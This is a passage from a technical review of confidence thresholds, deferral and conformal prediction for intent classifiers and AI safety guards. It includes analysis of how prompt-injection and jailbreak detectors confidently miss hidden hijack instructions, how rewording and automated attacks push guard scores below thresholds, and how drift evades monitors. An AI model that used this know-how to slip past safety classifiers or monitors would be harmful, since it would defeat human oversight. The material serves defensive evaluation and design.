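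In the letter-swap test mentioned earlier, they created a mismatch on purpose and kept the old threshold.

| Test set | Coverage, original | Coverage, letters swapped | Error, original | Error, letters swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BANKING77 | 89.63% | 74.00% | 2.65% | 6.04% |
| CLINC150 | 99.73% | 98.89% | 4.94% | 19.35% |
| HWU64 | 84.30% | 67.49% | 2.73% | 7.05% |

All three error rates exceed the 5% limit that the threshold was supposed to ensure. On BANKING77 and HWU64, many of the altered requests got lower scores, so the agent asked about more of them. But on CLINC150, the classifier had done so well on the calibration requests that the procedure chose a threshold that accepted almost everything, and nearly every new mistake passed it.

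In another test, out-of-scope requests made up 10% of the CLINC150 traffic, and accepting any of them counted as a mistake. The error rate reached 14.11%, which implies that the gate accepted about 96% of the out-of-scope requests. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini et al., 2021) distinguishes two reasons a model may need to abstain. One is ambiguity, when it is unclear which known label fits, and the other is novelty, when the request is unlike anything in the training data. The gate learned only from mistakes between known labels, and a novel request can still have a large margin. The paper describes a separate filter, placed before the classifier, that compares each request with the training data.

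Neither test involved an attacker. A fixed rule picked the swapped letters regardless of their effect on the label, and the people who wrote the out-of-scope requests weren't trying to get past a gate. The results therefore show how ordinary changes can affect the guarantee, but not how much an attacker could weaken it by choosing the wording.

### Offering several labels

A threshold gives the agent one label or none, while conformal prediction returns a set of labels that the agent can ask the customer to choose from. *Conformal Intent Classification and Clarification for Fast and Accurate Intent Recognition* (den Hengst, Altmeyer and colleagues, 2024) takes this approach.

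For each calibration request, the method computes 1 minus the softmax score of the correct label, which is large when the classifier is badly wrong. If there are 99 such requests and the designer wants the set to contain the correct label 95% of the time, the cutoff is the 95th smallest value. If a new request comes from the same source, the value for its correct label is equally likely to fall in any of 100 positions among the 99, so it has at least a 95% chance of being no larger than the cutoff.

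Suppose the cutoff is 0.96. The set then contains every label with a softmax score of at least 0.04. For the fee question, with scores of about 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02, the set contains "unexpected fee" and "declined payment" but not "lost card", so the agent asks which of the two the customer means. If the set has only one label, the agent acts on it. If it has more than seven, the agent asks the customer to rephrase or hands over to a person, because a longer list would be tedious to read.

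| Requests | Target | Right label in the set | Agent acts at once | Labels per question | Too ambiguous to ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BANKING77 | 97% | 98% | 73% | 2.84 | 4% |
| CLINC150 | 99% | 99% | 97% | 2.66 | 0% |
| HWU64 | 95% | 95% | 82% | 2.81 | 1% |
| Dutch banking data | 90% | 91% | 25% | 3.46 | 11% |

Den Hengst and colleagues used fine-tuned BERT for the three public collections and a similar model for the Dutch data, which come from a real company. The last row is probably the most informative for a bank. Even with the loosest target, the agent could act at once on only a quarter of the requests, and the set left out the right label in 9% of the cases the agent didn't reject.

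The guarantee holds across all the sets, but not necessarily across those with a single label, where the agent acts without asking. On the Dutch data, about 8% of requests get a set without the right label. If all of those sets had a single label, nearly a third of the agent's immediate actions would be wrong and the guarantee would still hold. That is a worst case, but a designer who cares about wrong actions also needs a bound on the error rate among immediate actions (the selective error). When the agent does ask, a dishonest customer can pick the label with the fewest checks.

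Out-of-scope requests are also a problem for this method. If it treats a request as out of scope when there are too many possible intents to ask about, its F1 score on CLINC150 is only 0.07. Tuning it with known out-of-scope examples raised the score to 0.91, but the tuned settings would also make the agent ask more questions and list more options in each.

### What a question can settle

*Foundation Models for Logistics Operations* (Yang, Bhatt and colleagues, 2025) describes a clarification loop for an agent that plans air transport. The agent must decide whether a user wants to query a database, update it or plan a route. A trained model maps the request and its proposed label to a point in a space where requests with the same goal lie close together. The system uses the point's distance from the nearest cluster center to estimate the chance that the label is right. If the estimate is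 below a threshold, the agent asks a specific question, such as whether to minimize cost or time, and checks again after the user answers.

On 200 test requests, the version that used this estimate for fine-tuning and clarification was 96% accurate, against 92% for a version that used softmax scores. Yang and colleagues call the estimate a guaranteed lower bound, which seems too strong. The estimate is the share of correct labels among all calibration examples at least as close to the center as the new request. Most of those examples are closer and presumably easier, so a request at the edge of a cluster is probably less likely to be labeled correctly than the estimate indicates. Unlike the Clopper–Pearson bound, the estimate also has no margin for sampling error, even though it relies on only 200 calibration examples.

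Repeating the check also gives a wrong label more chances to pass. If the chance is 5% in each round, independently of earlier rounds, a wrong label has about a 14% chance of passing at least once in three rounds. An honest user's answers should lower that chance, but a dishonest user can use each round to try again, so the number of rounds needs a limit. The tests measured how often the agent would ask and how accurate it was on the other requests, not how much users' answers would have helped.

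Sometimes the agent doesn't need to know the label. If both "unexpected fee" and "declined payment" begin with looking up the transaction, the agent can do that before asking anything. *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a rule. The agent should act if one action is acceptable under every plausible reading of the request, and ask if each reading is feasible but they call for different actions. If no action can satisfy the request, it should propose the smallest permitted change to the constraints. In the paper's tests on tasks such as scheduling meetings and choosing apartments, language models often asked or proposed a change when an acceptable action was already available.

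Other studies found the opposite error. According to the review in *AgentAbstain* (2026), one benchmark found that ten language models asked too rarely, and that the problem grew worse as conversations got longer. Another found that agents tended to invent missing details for a tool call instead of asking for them. The tasks differ, so these results don't contradict those of Li and colleagues, but they are a reason to test a model's judgment before relying on it to decide when to ask.

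The penalty for asking a question also varies. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) studies agents that share one person's limited attention and can also search documents for the answer. In its case study, an agent has to choose the cheapest supplier that meets a deadline it hasn't been told, and a search might reveal the deadline. If the person is available only a quarter of the time, the delay could raise the penalty for a question far above its normal value of 1.

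### Predicting a model's errors

A system can send doubtful cases to a reviewer instead of asking the user. *LLM Performance Predictors* (Bachar, Levi and colleagues, 2026, AAMAS) tests this on content moderation, where a language model decides whether a text or video breaks a rule. The model answers "yes", "no", "inconclusive evidence" or "inconclusive definition". A small meta-model then estimates the probability that the answer is right, using the token probabilities, the stated confidence and whether the first answer was inconclusive. An answer of "inconclusive evidence" sends the case to a senior reviewer, while "inconclusive definition" prompts a change to the policy.

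On a set of 1,680 labeled texts, the meta-model ranked errors better than token probabilities alone for all seven language models tested. AUROC rose from 0.84 to 0.93 for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 0.91 to 0.92 for GPT-4.1-mini. Results on short videos were mixed, and for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite the meta-model had a lower AUROC than token probabilities alone (0.68 against 0.75). Asking the models to reason step by step made them more confident and less well calibrated, so Bachar and colleagues left those results out.

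The paper also reports large savings. With GPT-4o-mini, the expected cost fell from $132 with the best simple score to $38, and the number of reviews fell from 331 to 148. The drop in reviews is convincing, but the dollar figures are not, because the formula counts the saving from each caught error twice. It charges the full cost of an error only when the error is missed, then also subtracts that cost for each error caught. Always trusting the model costs $127 for 135 errors, or about $0.94 each. The paper sets the cost of a review at about 0.64 of that, or $0.60, so 148 reviews alone would cost about $89. The reported F1 scores imply that the meta-model caught roughly 100 of the 135 errors. Adding $33 for the rest gives a total of about $122, only slightly less than the $127 for trusting every answer. By the same calculation, the best simple score would cost about $220.

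The cost rule explains why the possible savings were so small. When a review costs 0.64 times as much as a mistake, review is worthwhile only if the answer has less than a 36% chance of being right, and few answers fall below that. Bachar and colleagues usually found the best threshold near 0.5, and the double counting would have raised it.

If an agent's mistake were 50 times as bad as a review, trusting every answer would be as bad as doing 6,750 reviews. Keeping the same threshold would be as bad as doing about 1,900, mostly because of the 35 missed errors. Reviewing all of the roughly 900 answers would then be the best of the three options.

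## What happens to confidence when attacks change

Deferral works only if a classifier's mistakes tend to get lower confidence scores than its correct labels. Suppose a bank's guard model gives each request a probability of being unsafe. The agent acts if the probability is below 0.05, asks staff if it is between 0.05 and 0.50, and refuses if it is higher. A fraudulent request with a probability of 0.20 goes to staff, who may stop it. One with a probability of 0.002 is a confident miss, an unsafe request that the model scores as almost certainly safe, and the agent acts on it without asking staff.

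The bank could send every request above 0.001 to staff, including this one. But if half of all honest requests also score above 0.001, staff would have to review those too. *From Detection to Decision* (2026), a study of deferral for attack detectors, argues that the standard analysis of deferral doesn't suit security, because missed attacks and false alarms do different amounts of harm and reviewers make mistakes. For example, if the guard defers 60% of fraudulent requests to staff and passes the rest, and staff approve a tenth of those they see, 46% of fraudulent requests still get through.

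Typing errors and out-of-scope requests can get past a confidence threshold by accident, but attackers deliberately keep changing their methods. If the classifier's confidence fell with each change, the agent could at least use the drop to decide when to ask.

### Three detectors with frozen thresholds

*Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) measured the confidence of three prompt-injection detectors on the attacks they missed. In prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in text that an agent will read, such as an email, so that the agent follows them instead of doing its task. The detectors label untrusted text as an attack or not, rather than sorting users' requests by intent, so the results apply to request classifiers only by analogy. In both cases, though, the system proceeds whenever the score is below a threshold.

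The detectors were ProtectAI-v2 and two versions of Meta's Prompt Guard 2, with 86 million and 22 million parameters. For each one, Biswas set the threshold so that it flagged 1% of the harmless prompts in one public collection. The thresholds were very low, at 0.028, 0.004 and 0.021. Biswas then froze them and ran the detectors on five test sets:

- **Direct:** 263 attacks written as ordinary prompts, and the 399 harmless prompts that set the thresholds.
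- **Harmful instruction in a document:** 60 documents with an added instruction to include a scam or misinformation, and 778 harmless documents.
- **Hijack instruction in a document:** 150 documents with an added instruction that changes the model's task without asking for harmful content, and the same 778 harmless documents.
- **Jailbreak:** 396 jailbreak prompts and 398 harmless prompts.
- **Trigger words:** 339 harmless prompts containing words that are common in attacks.

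The table shows the false-negative rate, the share of attacks that each detector missed.

| Detector | Direct | Harmful, in a document | Hijack, in a document | Jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI-v2 | 55% | 65% | 69% | 14% |
| Prompt Guard 2, 86M | 53% | 22% | 69% | 1% |
| Prompt Guard 2, 22M | 84% | 90% | 97% | 8% |

All three classifiers did well on jailbreaks, which probably resemble their training data, and badly on hijacks. False alarm rates also changed. ProtectAI-v2 flagged 46% of the harmless prompts with trigger words and 40% of the harmless documents. It flagged only 31% of the documents with a hijack instruction, so the documents it flagged were less likely to contain a hijack than the ones it didn't.

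Biswas also gave the documents with added instructions to two small language models that had no other defence. The models followed the instructions in 41% and 43% of cases. The attacks that the two larger detectors missed worked about as often as the ones they caught, so the detectors weren't just missing attacks that would have failed anyway.

### How certain the misses were

Biswas defines severity as the average confidence that a missed attack is harmless. If $p_i$ is the probability of an attack that the detector gives to input $i$, and $M$ is the set of missed attacks, then

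$$S = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{i \in M}(1 - p_i)$$

Three missed attacks with scores of 0.001, 0.002 and 0.003 have a severity of 0.998. Biswas calculated severity wherever a detector missed at least ten attacks, and it was always between 0.99 and 1.00. It was just as high on the direct set, where the attacks had not been changed. Changing the attacks affected how many the detectors missed, but they stayed about as confident that the missed attacks were harmless.

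This result is less striking than it sounds, because a missed attack by definition scores below the threshold $t$, so its severity must be above $1 - t$. For the larger Prompt Guard 2, that means above 0.996. Biswas acknowledges this, and adds that the missed attacks had average scores of about 0.001 to 0.007, while the thresholds were 2 to 30 times higher. The low thresholds are more informative than the constant severity. In the direct set, almost all harmless prompts and more than half of the attacks scored below 0.03.

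Severity also doesn't measure how often a detector misses attacks. A detector that misses one attack in a million, but is nearly certain that the attack is benign, has the same severity as one that misses every attack with the same confidence. A designer should therefore read severity together with the false-negative rate.

Biswas's conclusion that deferral can't recover these misses is right for a rule such as "ask if confidence is below 0.90", which would let all of them through. But the selective classifiers of Geifman and El-Yaniv need only a good ranking of inputs, which near-certain scores can still provide.

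Biswas's fourth detector, for example, is a general language model with 7 billion parameters that answers whether a text contains an attack. Its score is computed from the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". Its severity was 1.000 on every set with attacks, and it missed 80.5% of the hijacks. Yet its AUROC for ranking hijack documents above harmless ones was 0.91, and it flagged only 0.1% of the harmless documents, so a designer could have lowered the threshold to catch more hijacks. Lowering the threshold wouldn't work for a guard whose scores are nearly all 0 or 1, like the reasoning guard in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*.

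The three original detectors' scores did not reliably separate hijacks from harmless documents. Their AUROC on hijacks was between 0.42 and 0.63, where 0.50 is chance. When Biswas reset their thresholds using the harmless documents, again allowing 1% false alarms, the detectors missed 96% to 100% of the hijacks. Having a person review the highest-scoring documents would have found only slightly more hijacks than reviewing documents at random, and with ProtectAI-v2 it would have found fewer. A hijack that a detector confidently scores as harmless will get past any rule that treats the score as a probability, but a different threshold can still catch it unless harmless inputs have similar scores.

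### Why a low pooled calibration error doesn't limit severity

An ordinary calibration test may not reveal confident misses. It calculates a pooled ECE over all $N$ inputs, both attacks and harmless ones, from the gap between each bin's average attack score and its share of attacks.

Biswas proves that the pooled error can't bound the severity of the misses. Suppose a detector misses $m$ attacks in a pool of $N$ examples, giving each a score of at most $\varepsilon$. Each miss then has a severity of at least $1-\varepsilon$, but together they add at most $m/N$ to the pooled error.

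The severity claim is immediate, since $1 - p_i$ is at least $1-\varepsilon$ for each missed attack. For the other claim, let $y_i$ be 1 for an attack and 0 for a harmless input. Multiplying a bin's gap by its size gives the sum of $p_i - y_i$ over its inputs, so

$$\text{ECE}_{\text{pooled}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_b \Bigl|\sum_{i \in b}(p_i - y_i)\Bigr|$$

Each missed attack adds one term, $p_i - 1$, to the sum for its bin. That term is between −1 and 0, so it can raise the absolute value of the sum by at most 1. The $m$ missed attacks can therefore raise the pooled error by at most $m/N$.

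Suppose a classifier misses 10 attacks among 10,000 inputs, giving each a score of 0.01. These misses raise the pooled error by at most 0.001, while their severity is 0.99. Among 100,000 inputs, the most they can raise it drops to 0.0001, and severity stays the same. The misses can even lower the pooled error. If the 9,990 harmless inputs in the first example also score 0.01, their average score is 0.01 too high, and adding the attacks narrows the gap to 0.009.

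To avoid this dilution, Biswas also calculates the error on attacks alone. Every attack has a true label of 1, so the attack-conditional calibration error is simply 1 minus the average score of the attacks:

$$\text{ECE}_{\text{atk}} = 1 - \frac{1}{N^+}\sum_{i:\,y_i = 1} p_i$$

where $N^+$ is the number of attacks. For the larger Prompt Guard 2 on documents with harmful instructions, the pooled error was 0.062 and the attack-conditional error was 0.907.

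Biswas writes that a standard audit would pass the detector, which had a pooled error of 0.062. But a careful auditor would notice that this is barely better than scoring every document zero, which would have given a pooled error of 0.072 because only 60 of the 838 documents (7.2%) were attacks.

The attack-conditional error of 0.907 can make the detector look less effective than it was. The detector caught 78% of these attacks because its threshold was only 0.004. The attacks it caught had an average score of about 0.12, which was well above the threshold but low enough to make the error large.

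A detector can be perfectly calibrated and still have a large attack-conditional error, which is Biswas's measure. Suppose 1,000 inputs score 0.10 and exactly 100 of them are attacks. The scores are perfectly calibrated, but the attack-conditional error is 0.90 because it counts only how far the attacks score below 1 and ignores the 900 harmless inputs with the same score. The measure agrees with calibration error only when a detector separates attacks from harmless inputs almost perfectly.

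Martin-Maroto, Abderrahaman-Elena and de Polavieja (2026), in *Beyond ECE*, separately prove that a very low ECE is compatible with unlimited overconfidence. Their alternative, the calibrated size ratio, counts each wrong label more heavily the more confident it was:

$$\text{CSR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i\ \text{wrong}} \frac{1}{1 - c_i}$$

where $c_i$ is the confidence in the label. The ratio should be close to 1 for a calibrated classifier, and a higher value indicates overconfidence. Ten misses with confidence 0.99 among 10,000 inputs give a ratio of 0.1, so they are no evidence of overconfidence. If all 10,000 labels had that confidence, about 100 should be wrong. With confidence 0.9999, the same ten misses give a ratio of 10.

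The ratio for Biswas's hijack set depends heavily on how common attacks are. The larger Prompt Guard 2 missed 104 hijacks among 928 documents, with an average attack score of about 0.002. If each miss had that score, the misses alone would give a ratio of about 56, which is extreme overconfidence. But about one document in six in this set was an attack. If only one in a thousand were, the ratio would be about 0.35. The same low scores could therefore be reasonable for a bank's ordinary traffic but badly wrong during an attack. Attackers control how common attacks are, because anyone who finds a text that scores 0.002 can send it many times.

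### Harmful words and hidden instructions

Biswas suggests that the detectors respond to harmful-sounding content, largely regardless of whether someone has planted an instruction in a document. To check this, Biswas tested the detectors on instructions with harmful and harmless wording, each on its own and inside a document. The table shows the average attack score.

| Detector | Harmless wording, alone | Harmless wording, in a document | Harmful wording, alone | Harmful wording, in a document |
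|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI-v2 | 0.523 | 0.070 | 0.226 | 0.086 |
| Prompt Guard 2, 86M | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.105 | 0.072 |
| Prompt Guard 2, 22M | 0.049 | 0.003 | 0.056 | 0.012 |

The explanation fits the 86M detector well, because harmful wording raised its score a lot and placing the instruction in a document made little difference. It fits the other two less well. ProtectAI-v2 gave higher scores to harmless wording than to harmful wording when the instruction stood alone, and the 22M detector scored the two about the same. None of the three gave a high score to a harmlessly worded instruction in a document, even though planting it there makes it an attack. A further test suggested that the surrounding text, rather than the added length, lowered ProtectAI-v2's score.

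If request classifiers work like the 86M detector, they would classify a fraudulent request in ordinary business language as safe. That is plausible, but Biswas didn't test it and describes this experiment as exploratory. Biswas also found that automatic rewording raised the miss rates of the two larger detectors, although it stopped many of the attacks from working.

Some of the hijack labels are debatable. Biswas reports excluding instructions that a guard might rightly consider harmless, such as translating a reply, but 30 of the 150 hijacks are instructions to translate. Without them, the miss rates of the two larger detectors fall only slightly, from 69% each to 64% and 66%.

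The small test sets are a more serious limitation. All the hijacks come from one collection, and the texts have a median length of only 19 tokens. The larger Prompt Guard 2 model's miss rate is based on just 13 missed documents with harmful instructions, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 33%. The three detectors are also much smaller than current language models, and Biswas is the paper's only author.

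### Other tests of the same detectors

No one seems to have independently repeated the severity measurements, but other studies have tested how often these detectors miss attacks. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) used about 105,000 texts from 18 collections, including the one that supplied Biswas's documents. Prompt Guard 2 caught 37% of the attacks hidden in documents and other outside data, and ProtectAI-v2 caught 8%. These results support Biswas's finding that the detectors are weak on hidden instructions.

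The jailbreak results differ more. Prompt Guard 2 caught 48.5% of the jailbreaks in Fomin's data, while the larger version caught 99% in Biswas's. The thresholds may explain much of the gap. Biswas's very low threshold also flagged 17% of the harmless prompts in the jailbreak set, while Fomin measured a false alarm rate of 0.4%.

Fomin's main experiment shows why a good test result may not carry over to new attacks. Fomin trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of four language models. AUROC was at least 0.996 when the training and test examples came from the same collections, but fell to between 0.83 and 0.92 when Fomin tested on a collection left out of training. A separate classifier identified a text's collection 96.6% of the time, so a detector could do well partly by recognising the source of a text. Fomin didn't report how confident the classifiers were about their misses.

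On about 8,000 test inputs in *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026), the larger Prompt Guard 2 caught only 13.6% of attacks at its default threshold, but its AUROC was 0.93. The paper attributes the low detection rate to a badly placed threshold, since the scores ranked the inputs well, so a designer could partly fix the problem with a better threshold. For Biswas's hijacks, the same detector's AUROC was 0.63. A designer therefore can't tell from one set of attacks whether changing the threshold will help with another.

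### How error rates drift over months

Attacks can also change gradually. For *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) collected about 3,900 jailbreak prompts and 19,650 harmless ones from February to December 2023. They trained a detector on the first month's prompts and left it unchanged. Over the next nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%.

In this case, the detector's confidence scores did give some warning. Piet and colleagues found that the lowest score it gave to any jailbreak each day fell slowly over the months. The drift was gradual enough for the detector to be retrained each week on its own labels, with no new human labels. With this retraining, it caught 99.7% of jailbreaks at a false alarm rate of 0.1%, compared with 95.8% for the unchanged detector.

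Retraining only on the half of the prompts with the least certain labels made the detector slightly worse. At a false alarm rate of 1%, it caught 97.8% of jailbreaks, compared with 98.0% without retraining. Self-training also did worse than no retraining at that false alarm rate when it started with one week of human labels instead of a month.

When a self-trained detector confidently misses a new attack, it adds that attack to its training data as a harmless prompt. Piet and colleagues tested two kinds of automatically generated attack that weren't in their collection. The self-trained detector caught only 9% of one kind and 12% of the other. Another method, which checks whether suspicious wording makes a test model give harmful replies, caught 40% and 59%, respectively.

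Because of how the data were produced, these results are limited evidence about today's attackers. Piet and colleagues produced about 3,000 of the jailbreak prompts by sampling from 76 known jailbreaks according to votes on a website listing them. The same jailbreaks therefore appeared many times, which probably made the drift easier to follow. They also assumed that attackers didn't adapt to the detector.

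A classifier can also fail because its designer changes the model that produces its embeddings. In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on embeddings of online comments, then added noise to the embeddings to imitate a model update. The classifier's accuracy fell to 51.7%, about the level of guessing, but its average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73. It made 72% of its errors with confidence above 0.80.

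Sahoo and colleagues caution that real updates may change embeddings differently than random noise does. The noise also seems much larger than they state. They equate a noise level of 0.02 with a rotation of about 1 degree, but their formula adds random noise of that size to each of the 896 dimensions, which would rotate an embedding by about 31 degrees. The experiment shows that confidence can stay high after a classifier stops working, but it isn't good evidence that small updates cause this.

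### Monitoring scores without labels

Designers rarely find out quickly which labels were wrong, so they may want to watch the classifier's scores. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, used a monitor that compares the latest 100 scores with an earlier reference set and raises an alarm if the two distributions differ too much at any point. For example, if 5% of the reference scores but 40% of the recent ones are above 0.50, the difference is at least 0.35.

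The monitor detected 87% of the changes, after about 40 inputs on average. However, the new inputs were mostly harmful and the reference inputs were harmless, which makes a change easy to detect. If one input in a thousand is an attack, attacks can shift the distribution of scores by at most 0.001. Attacks that the classifier confidently misses may not shift it at all, because their scores look like those of harmless inputs. On more varied traffic, false alarms were 5.4 times as frequent unless Leong recalibrated the monitor.

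After an alarm, Leong tried to restore the guarantee of conformal prediction by giving more weight to calibration examples that resembled the new inputs. For three of the four classifiers, every calibration example received the same weight, so the correction had no effect and produced no warning. Compressing each embedding to 32 numbers helped two of these three classifiers on the only kind of change Leong tested it on.

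Comparing two classifiers can reveal misses that aren't apparent from one classifier's score. An automated attack made Leong's main classifier label 49 harmful inputs as safe, and disagreement with Llama Guard flagged 37 of them. But attackers can also adapt to this check. When Leong gave an attack full access to two closely related classifiers, it pushed both scores below 0.50 for 11 of 20 prompts.

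Training may also make confidence scores more useful when conditions change. Biswas recommends penalising confident misses during training. The closest test is by Pham and colleagues, who penalised overconfidence more than underconfidence. They chose a deferral threshold on familiar data and applied it to unfamiliar agent records and written policies. Without the penalty, the guard deferred most cases but was accurate on those it decided, and with the penalty it decided far more. Their test changed the format of the cases and the rules the guard had to apply, so it doesn't show whether the penalty would also help against someone searching for confident misses.

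## Whether training can stop rewording from changing the label

Deferring uncertain requests does not catch risky requests that the classifier confidently labels low-risk, so a designer has to prevent these errors or limit what a low-risk label permits. Advocates of training favour prevention, by teaching the classifier to give a request the same label however someone words it. Evidence shows this training can make labels much more consistent, though mostly for rewordings like those in the training data.

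### Measuring stability under rewording

Let $R(x)$ be the set of all wordings that seek the same thing as request $x$, including $x$ itself. A classifier $f$ is robust on $x$ if it gives the correct label $y$ to all of them:

$$f(x') = y \quad \text{for every } x' \in R(x)$$

Three measures follow from this definition.

- The label-flip rate is the share of requests for which at least one rewording gets a different label from the original.
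- Worst-case accuracy is the share of requests for which every wording gets the correct label.
- The downgrade rate is the share of high-risk requests for which at least one wording gets a low-risk label.

A low flip rate means little without one of the other two measures, because a classifier that labels everything "low risk" has a flip rate of zero.

Ordinary tests use one wording per request and report the average error, which can look reassuring. Suppose each wording of a high-risk request had an independent 2% chance of a downgrade. The chance that at least one of 50 wordings gets through would be

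$$1 - 0.98^{50} \approx 0.64$$

The 64% figure illustrates how fast small risks add up, but the true figure could be higher or lower because real attempts aren't independent. If a classifier missed every wording of 2% of requests and no wording of the others, 50 attempts at a request would succeed no more often than one. But a person who sees which attempts fail can choose the next wording accordingly, and may soon do much better than 2% per attempt.

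Nobody can list all of $R(x)$, so researchers test a sample. Adding wordings to the sample can raise but never lower the flip and downgrade rates, so a flip rate from ten paraphrases isn't comparable with one from fifty.

### Training a guard on paraphrases

Pinneri and Louizos trained six guard models to give similar scores to paraphrases of a chatbot's reply, where the score is the probability that the reply is safe. The two polite refusals mentioned earlier had scores of 0.98 and 0.41.

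To build the paraphrase sets, a small language model, Qwen 1.5 with 4 billion parameters, rewrote each reply several times and then judged which versions kept the meaning. In a test on sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity, only 64% of the pairs the model accepted were close in meaning. Accepting only its most confident judgments raised that to 83% or more but discarded most of the genuine paraphrases. Some of the label changes in the study may therefore be correct, because the rewording had changed the meaning.

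The second step computes one target score for each set. An average would be simple, but a few high scores can pull it up. The method instead converts the scores to logits and checks whether they are skewed, using the quartiles $Q_1$, $Q_2$ and $Q_3$:

$$\text{skew} = \frac{Q_3 + Q_1 - 2Q_2}{Q_3 - Q_1}$$

The target is, for instance, the 25th percentile of the scores if a few paraphrases score much higher than the rest, or the 75th if a few score much lower. If the scores are roughly symmetric, it is the 40th, which is slightly cautious.

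If five paraphrases of a request score 0.20, 0.25, 0.30, 0.80 and 0.95, their mean is 0.50, the boundary between safe and unsafe. The skew is about 0.8, so the target is the 25th percentile, 0.25, and training pushes the two high scores down toward it.

The third step adjusts a small set of added weights to reduce the average distance between the paraphrases' scores $p_i$ and the target $\hat{p}$:

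$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}|p_i - \hat{p}|$$

In the example, this loss starts at 0.27. No step uses a human label, which avoids the cost of labeling but also means that training can reinforce the guard's mistakes. Suppose the scores were 0.05, 0.20, 0.70, 0.75 and 0.80, and the reply was harmful. The target would be 0.75, and training would push the two lowest scores toward "safe", even though the guard had classified those wordings correctly.

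The table shows results before and after training. Accuracy and expected calibration error (ECE) were measured on BeaverTails, a set of replies with human safety labels.

| Guard model | Label-flip rate | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 44.5% → 24.7% | 72.5% → 74.5% | 25.6% → 18.3% |
| Llama Guard 3, 1B | 50.9% → 18.2% | 68.7% → 72.0% | 28.3% → 18.5% |
| Granite Guardian, 8B | 27.9% → 9.1% | 80.8% → 82.9% | 8.7% → 12.7% |
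| Granite Guardian, 2B | 28.4% → 15.2% | 79.9% → 79.8% | 4.7% → 8.9% |
| ShieldGemma, 9B | 29.8% → 15.7% | 47.7% → 49.1% | 48.3% → 44.4% |
| ShieldGemma, 2B | 35.0% → 6.5% | 48.0% → 49.1% | 48.3% → 42.3% |

Flip rates fell by 58% on average, and accuracy rose by about 1.6 percentage points. The smaller ShieldGemma became the most consistent guard model but still mislabeled half of the replies, so a model can be consistent without being accurate. Training toward the plain mean often lowered flip rates further, but it did so by pushing scores up toward "safe", and accuracy fell.

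These flip rates are unweighted averages over three groups of replies: those the guard originally scored as clearly unsafe, ambiguous and clearly safe. The first group matters most for downgrades. Before training, between 36% and 75% of the clearly unsafe replies had at least one paraphrase that the guard labeled safe. Training cut the average from about 50% to 10% for the larger guards and from about 55% to 7% for the smaller ones. (Round figures such as 50%, 60% and 75% suggest that this group contained few replies, so the exact rates are uncertain.)

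Pinneri and Louizos also tested styles that weren't in the training data, such as legal and Shakespearean English. The flip rate for clearly unsafe replies fell for all six guards, but was still between 17% and 37%. For clearly safe replies, it rose for three of the six, and the larger Granite Guardian's rate went from 19% to 27%. The guards had learned something more general than the training paraphrases, but rewording still often changed their labels.

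The calibration results also vary by model. The paper describes the ECE reduction for the Llama Guard models as 35% to 40%, but its figures give 28% for the larger model and 35% for the smaller. Granite Guardian was well calibrated before training, and its ECE rose. The temperatures that best corrected its scores after training were 0.57 and 0.75. Values below 1 mean the scores had become underconfident. Training probably makes scores less extreme, which improves calibration if a guard is overconfident but worsens it if the guard is already well calibrated. After temperature correction, the larger Granite Guardian was better calibrated than before training, with an ECE of 4.5%, but the smaller one was still worse.

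The reverse link, from calibration to consistency, is weaker than it appears. Temperature scaling leaves every label unchanged, as acknowledged in the paper's appendix. It reduced flips among ShieldGemma's ambiguous replies from 50% to 3% only by changing which replies counted as ambiguous.

All of this concerns natural rewordings, and a person trying to get a low-risk label won't paraphrase at random.

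### Learned boundaries and activation statistics

Chen and colleagues studied how to route prompts to specialised models, and they tested rewordings meant to mislead. They compared classifiers trained on labeled examples with two methods that only compute statistics from a language model's activations. Their labels are subjects such as mathematics and code, so the results are only indirect evidence about risk labels.

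For each token $t$ of a prompt with $T$ tokens, a layer of the language model produces a list of $d$ numbers, $y_t$. VecStat records the mean and variance of each number across the prompt. NormStat keeps only the length of each list, then takes the mean and variance of the lengths. The two means are

$$S_{\text{vec}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} y_t \qquad\qquad S_{\text{norm}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\|y_t\|}{\sqrt{d}}$$

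Each method compares a new prompt's statistics with the stored statistics for every label and picks the closest label. NormStat needs little memory but discards direction. For example, the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) both have length 5, so NormStat couldn't distinguish two labels that differed only in direction.

The trained classifiers were small neural networks and a linear probe that used the same language model's activations. Nearly all the methods separated mathematics, code and general text well, but training helped a lot on the finer task of sorting mathematics problems into seven subfields. With Qwen3-32B as the language model, average accuracy over the subfields was about 79% for the best-known variant, a network trained on averaged activations, compared with 57% for the better version of VecStat and 35% for NormStat. VecStat recognised only 3% of the prealgebra problems.

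The classifiers' order changed when GPT-4o rewrote 500 mathematics problems to look like programming tasks, at three levels of disguise. The table shows how often each classifier still chose "mathematics". The classifiers in all but the last row use Qwen3-32B's activations.

| Classifier | Original | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained on averaged activations | 87% | 12% | 0.4% | 0% |
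| Network trained on the last token | 97% | 62% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| VecStat | 97% | 71% | 32% | 0% |
| NormStat | 98% | 92% | 81% | 0% |
| GPT-5, asked directly | not reported | 98% | 98% | 64% |

Chen and colleagues suggest that the trained networks learned a boundary based on typical vocabulary, so adding programming words moved a problem across it. That is plausible, but the experiment only disguised mathematics problems as programming problems, so a classifier biased towards the label "mathematics" would score well even if it could not tell the two apart. NormStat may be such a classifier. With the same language model, it correctly labelled only 25% of the ordinary problems in HumanEval, a set of programming tasks. VecStat correctly labelled 99% of them, so its advantage on the medium level is better evidence of resistance to rewording. With the smaller Qwen3-8B, NormStat did no better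 than the last-token network on the easy level.

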